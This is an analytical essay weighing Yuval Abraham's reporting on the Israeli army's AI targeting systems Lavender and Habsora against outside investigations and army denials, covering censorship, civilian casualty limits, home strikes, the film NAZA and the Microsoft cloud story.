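In April 2024 the Guardian identified Yossi Sariel as the commander of Unit 8200. The Lavender report had quoted his book but given only his pen name. Israeli media still withhold the name of the unit's commander. When Ben Kimon listed the generals at Zamir's September 2026 meeting about the film NAZA, he gave the full names of the head of the air force and the chief military lawyer, but called the commander of Unit 8200 "Brigadier General A."

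A newspaper edited in London can print a name that an Israeli outlet leaves out, but the censor claims some authority over foreign media. During the 2014 Gaza war, it told the New York Times, which had reported on a soldier's capture, to submit future reporting on the subject for review, according to Common Dreams' *Israel's Military Censors Demand 'Prior Review' of NYT's Gaza Reporting* (2014). The rules cover anyone who reports from inside Israel, so a foreign newspaper's Jerusalem staff are more exposed than its editors at home.

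Israeli journalists who work with foreign media run a greater risk. In 2025 the Israeli channel i24 reported that Mandelblit had asked the attorney general to investigate journalists who had allegedly evaded the censor by passing restricted information to foreign outlets. The attorney general refused. The censor might view a partnership like Abraham's in the same way if the foreign partner printed something that the censor had cut from the Israeli version. There is no public evidence that this happened with Lavender. It is unclear whether the Guardian worked from the full interviews or only from material the censor had approved.

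### Shock abroad, approval at home

Abraham said the Lavender report caused an uproar abroad, where the UN and the White House both commented on it. Israeli media covered it less, and the mainstream outlets that did were often favourable, presenting the system as proof of an advanced army hunting down its enemies. Abraham and his podcast host, the +972 editor Ben Reiff, recalled a similar response to their joint investigation with the Guardian into Israeli spying on the International Criminal Court. Some Israelis thought the spying reflected well on the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

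This is Abraham's impression, not a survey of the coverage, but it fits what others have observed about the outlets' position. The Reuters Institute's *As Israeli mainstream TV ignores Gazans' suffering* describes such outlets' audience and impact in Israel as very limited. Favourable coverage also doesn't confirm the details, because a commentator who admires the technology has accepted that it exists but probably hasn't checked how often it was wrong.

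Publication in the Guardian changed how Israeli media treated Abraham's stories. He said Israeli outlets often reported that the Guardian had exposed something but paid less attention to what it had exposed. They also responded when an investigation had practical consequences, as one about Microsoft later did.

The censor can't be blamed for most of this, since it had already cleared the Lavender report for Israeli readers. +972 makes the same point about the war as a whole in its reports on censorship. The censor does not stop Israeli media from reporting what the bombing has done to civilians in Gaza, and the magazine holds editors and journalists responsible for leaving it out.

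### Was the film NAZA submitted?

The film NAZA has Israeli directors and a British producer, so it falls somewhere between the two systems. The censor would have reviewed any testimony in the film that +972 and Local Call had already published. Neither the directors nor the army appears to have said publicly whether anyone submitted the film itself.

Nobody appears to have submitted the finished film to the censor before its premiere on 10 September 2026. Five days later, Eichner and Halabi (2026) reported in *כל המוסדות בישראל כשלו בהשגת עותק של נז"א* that every Israeli institution had failed to obtain a copy. The censor is a military office, so an ordinary submission would have given the army one. Ben Kimon also reported that the army was examining whether the film disclosed information barred from publication, a question that the censor's approval would largely have answered. Neither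 report is conclusive, because the directors could have submitted a transcript or selected passages, and the censor may not share what it receives with the rest of the army.

The directors offered the film to Israeli cinemas for free, but no chain accepted, according to Ynet's *גם בישראל* (2026). On 7 December it became available online for free with Hebrew subtitles.

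## How the claims compare with outside evidence and the army's denials

The Guardian worked from Abraham's own interviews, so its reporting is not independent support for his claims. The most useful independent evidence appeared in two American newspapers in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), published in the New York Times, drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Even if all six of Abraham's Lavender sources were among those 25, about 20 were new. The Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on documents and on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Both newspapers credited +972 with first reporting some details about Lavender, but they had their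 own sources for those details.

Human Rights Watch (2024) relied more on existing reporting. It studied four of the army's digital tools using media reports, official statements, interviews and operational data it had found itself, which the army had apparently put online by mistake. It could not document when or where the army used the tools.

### Habsora and the pace of the bombing

The army doesn't dispute that Habsora exists or that it saves time. Human Rights Watch found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the army's website that describe such a tool, and the 2023 article names Habsora. In a public account of its targeting software, the IDF (2024) said it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021.

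Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force got through much of its pre-war list of targets within days, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of new ones each day. Two of the Post's sources said that Habsora refilled the list, which let the bombing continue without a break. This supports Abraham's suggestion that the software kept the army from running out of targets, but the share of targets that came from it is still unknown. The nearest figure is for 2021. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that data science helped the army hit 450 targets that year, which would be 30% of the 1,500 it struck.

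The army denies that AI picks targets by itself. In its October 2026 rebuttal of the film NAZA, it said, "Artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). But Abraham's two articles didn't claim that it had. His sources described an officer who approved each recommendation, however briefly.

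Some outside analysts also thought the first report described a more autonomous system than seemed likely. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called it unlikely that even the Israeli army had an AI so sophisticated and autonomous. The software the Post later described was sophisticated but not autonomous. It was built on hundreds of separate algorithms, with an analyst vetting the results and a senior officer adding targets to the list.

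### Is Lavender a database or a rating system?

In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said it did not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

The dispute over whether to call Lavender a "database" is mostly about wording, because a database can hold a score for each person in it. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to Kingsley as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Their description is closer to the army's than to Abraham's, and Kingsley doesn't mention ratings.

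The evidence is against the army's denial that it predicts who is a militant. Three people told the Post that Lavender is an algorithmic program, developed in 2020, that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In the 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. In its longer account, last updated on 19 October 2026, the army still calls Lavender a database but does not repeat the denial about prediction. It also says that Habsora points analysts to objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation", which is a prediction about buildings.

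Human Rights Watch identified the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software treats everyone not already known to be a militant as unlabelled. The unlabelled group contains both undiscovered militants and ordinary civilians, and nothing in the data distinguishes them, so a person with a high score may be either. Human Rights Watch considers the method inadequate for identifying lawful targets. This objection is strongest if the army selects targets by score alone, since a wrong score does less harm if analysts only use it to choose whom to investigate next.

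The army denies that Lavender is a list of people it may attack. Three officers told Kingsley that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. The army answered that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. In other units, officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

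Months earlier, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott had argued in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the two sides could both be right, because the army was describing what the tools were designed to do and Abraham's sources were describing how officers used them under pressure. The Times's findings fit this explanation well, at least for some units. Neither newspaper confirmed that Lavender had marked 37,000 people or that a tenth of its selections were wrong.

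### How carefully officers checked

According to two of the Post's sources, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human analysts to validate a Lavender prediction before the war, and the army cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times officers only had to confirm that the target was male, which is what Abraham's sources had said.

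The Post reported that vetting a target from Habsora or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Even the shortest review lasted nine times as long as the 20 seconds B. described. B. may have been unusually quick, or he may have been timing only one step. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit.

The outside evidence shows that some reviews were minimal, but not that most were. Abraham has sometimes claimed more, as when he said in +972 Magazine's podcast that checking the target's sex was the only form of supervision for "many, many months". The newspapers' findings don't support that claim for the whole army, and some of his own sources remembered a much shorter period.

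In reply, the army points to its written procedures, which require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. These rules don't show how officers behaved in October 2023, though they may well exist as the army describes them.

Elliott tried to test the claim of careful review by estimating how long lawyers had for each target. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, had estimated that at most 50 lawyers worked on the Gaza war in rotation, and Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is far longer than 20 seconds, but still short for a decision that could kill a family. The estimate is rough because the army had vetted some of these targets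 before the war.

Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer need not review every target, since commanders learn to apply the law themselves. Elliott replied that Israel cites legal review as proof that its strikes are lawful. Cox is probably right about how armies work, but his point also weakens Israel's defence, because if lawyers reviewed only some of the targets, their review doesn't show that strikes on the others were lawful.

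Mimran and Gal Dahan had defended the process in an article, calling the AI tools only a very preliminary stage of it. Mimran was less confident when he spoke to the Post. He called AI a game-changer for pace, but when asked about quality, he said "I don't think so".

### How many civilian deaths the army allowed

The claim about how many civilians the army was willing to put at risk in a strike has the best outside support. Kingsley reported in The New York Times that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the army's leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The Times checked the orders it had seen with officers who knew their content. In earlier wars the limit was often zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more.

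| Account | Junior target | Senior target |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender report | 15 or 20 | more than 100; about 300 in one case |
| Kingsley | 20; from 5 November, more than 10 only with special permission | more than 100, on a few occasions |
| Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, cited by the Post | about 15 | far more than 15 |
| The film NAZA | 20 | 200 |

Abraham published the limit for junior militants eight months before the Times did, and the order shows that his sources were about right. It also helps show how long the limit lasted, which his sources disagreed about. The most permissive rule applied for about four weeks, until 5 November. By late January, officers needed special permission for nearly all deadly strikes on junior militants.

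Outside support is weaker for the claims about strikes on senior commanders. Four officers told Kingsley that generals or political leaders occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians, and three of them named the strike on Ibrahim Biari. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian casualties, estimated that that attack killed at least 125 other people. No source outside Abraham's reporting has confirmed the figure of 300 civilians for the strike on Ayman Nofal.

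The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, but in its October 2026 rebuttal it said that its directives had never granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 or 200. Much of this disagreement is about wording, because an order can let an officer approve up to 20 expected deaths and still require him to judge each strike on its merits. Whether officers under pressure treated the limit as permission is still disputed. The army has released nothing that would settle this, such as the number of strikes within the limit that officers rejected as disproportionate.

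Shapiro reported that one person in the film said commanders had approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians. Abraham told Reuters at the premiere that it "can be 500 NAZA", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. The army denied this, saying it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that. It also said nobody had seriously alleged a strike that killed so many, but this point carries less weight because an approved strike can kill far fewer people than expected.

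According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the army also said that an interviewee who gave such testimony might remember a preliminary estimate of how many civilians were in an area and not know what precautions followed. The army complained that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. Without these details, neither side's version can be tested, and the claim about 500 deaths is much weaker than the claim about 20. Kingsley did find the number 500 in an order of 8 October, but that order limited how many civilians all strikes together could endanger in a day. The army dropped the limit two days later.

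In November 2026 the army's chief lawyer, Itai Ofir, attacked the film's use of its title. *‘The film distorts reality’* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes him as saying that armies estimate collateral damage to prevent or reduce it. "An indifferent army would not count," he said. "It would simply strike." He added that such estimates had led commanders to change or cancel strikes many times, and that his officers help validate targets and draft orders.

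Abraham had already argued the reverse in the podcast, saying that the idea of collateral damage let soldiers accept almost any harm to civilians as long as they could name a military objective. An estimate of civilian deaths can lead a cautious commander to cancel a strike, but it can also reassure a less cautious one that the deaths are within the rules.

Ofir's argument also depends on how well the army counted the people in a house. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers routinely used the crude model Abraham's sources had described, which assumed that a house had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. The army estimated that rate from phone signals in each of 620 sectors. The data that Human Rights Watch found online also divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm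 what the data were for, but the data are rare documentary evidence supporting the officers' descriptions.

The model could be badly wrong. In November 2023 the army bombed a house in a mostly deserted part of Gaza City, and said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. If 80% of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have predicted about three people inside. Two surviving brothers said there were 52, and that at least 42 died. The army did not answer the Times's questions about the model, and it may have used a better method in this case. Starting that November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy.

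Eleven officers said that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike, so it could hardly have learned how far off its estimates were. The army replied in 2026 that it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. Both statements could be true, because the army had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023.

### Bombing people at home

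Abraham claims that the army deliberately bombed suspected militants at home. The army "outright rejects" any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. That denial does not rule out the narrower possibility that the army routinely chose to strike suspected militants at home.

The outside evidence supports the narrower version. Kingsley found that the October order let officers bomb ordinary fighters at home with their relatives, and that planners might prepare a missile strike if a target seemed to be staying the night. One common method of finding militants flagged a phone when it was near its owner's home address. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm the technical details. One of the Post's sources described software that matched photographs of people inside their homes against pictures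 of Hamas members. He said commanders accepted that relatives in those photographs would die too.

The Times also compared two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. In 2014 the army telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the family home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. The order of 7 October had made such warnings optional.

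None of this shows that the army wanted to kill the families. In the podcast, Abraham gave mostly practical reasons for the strikes on homes. He said the army finds it easier to locate people at home, and an army that needs tens of thousands of targets soon turns to private houses. The army blames Hamas for operating among civilians, and Abraham doesn't deny that it does. But that cannot explain a strike on a man who is at home with his family and not fighting.

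The film also claims that hearing "daddy's home" on a child's phone could be enough to trigger an airstrike. Kingsley's sources said that officers hacked targets' phones and listened to nearby conversations to find out who else was with the target. Neither newspaper reported that overhearing such a phrase could trigger a strike.

### Anonymous sources and the focus on AI

Cox made the most serious case against relying on the reports. He argued that no court would convict anyone on hearsay from unnamed people whose credibility nobody can assess, and that scholars should not accuse an army of war crimes on that basis. Elliott replied that he trusted the outlets' methods and that much of what the sources said matched the army's own statements. His reply was reasonable for the software, but in April 2024 it was weak for the casualty limits, which the army had not confirmed. The orders that the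 Times later reviewed are a better answer to Cox, although readers still have to trust the newspaper's account of them.

In *Yuval Abraham put Israel's defenders in the dock*, Israel National News commentator Fern Sidman (2026) objected to the authority audiences gave the film, arguing that a festival prize does not make a director all-knowing and that an Israeli passport does not put his accusations beyond dispute. She is right on both points. The case for believing Abraham depends on how well other reporters' sources and records match his.

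Arguably, the attention to AI also obscures what people decided. Commanders, not software, chose to pursue every junior militant and set the limit at 20. On this view, a report about permitted deaths would have mattered just as much if officers had compiled the target list by hand. Elliott, who harshly criticized the bombing, thought the tools could be useful if enough analysts checked their output.

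Steven Feldstein, who researches military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the software and the looser limits on civilian deaths multiply each other's effect. The number of civilian deaths the rules permit is roughly the number of strikes times the limit for each strike. Suppose that software lets an army find and strike ten times as many targets, and commanders raise the limit from 5 to 20. The permitted total then rises fortyfold, because there are ten times as many strikes and each is allowed four times as many deaths. Without the software, the army might have run short of targets before the higher limit led to so many deaths. The human decisions were still necessary, and Abraham's reporting covers them as much as it covers the AI.

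### The Microsoft story

In 2025 Abraham and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. An outside company could check this claim, unlike those about Lavender. Abraham said in the podcast that Israeli media first dismissed the story as probably untrue, and that Microsoft then confirmed it independently and cut off the unit's access to the technology.

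Earlier reporting had made Abraham's story plausible. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), based on internal company information, found that the Israeli army had more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers by July 2024, an amount that had doubled within months. This showed how heavily the army relied on Microsoft, and Abraham's story added details of what one unit stored there.

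Microsoft had good reason to want the story to be false, so its confirmation is good evidence that Abraham's methods can produce accurate reports about a secretive unit. But one success should change a sceptic's mind only moderately. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Abraham is a very reliable reporter, whose main claims are true 90% of the time, or a poor one, whose claims are true half the time. She should then give his next claim a 70% chance of being true before Microsoft's confirmation and about 76% after it.

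The claims also differ in who can check them. Microsoft could look at its own accounts, but it had no way to know how long an officer spent on a name in October 2023 or how often Lavender was wrong. Only the army has the records that would show this, and it has not let any outsider examine them.
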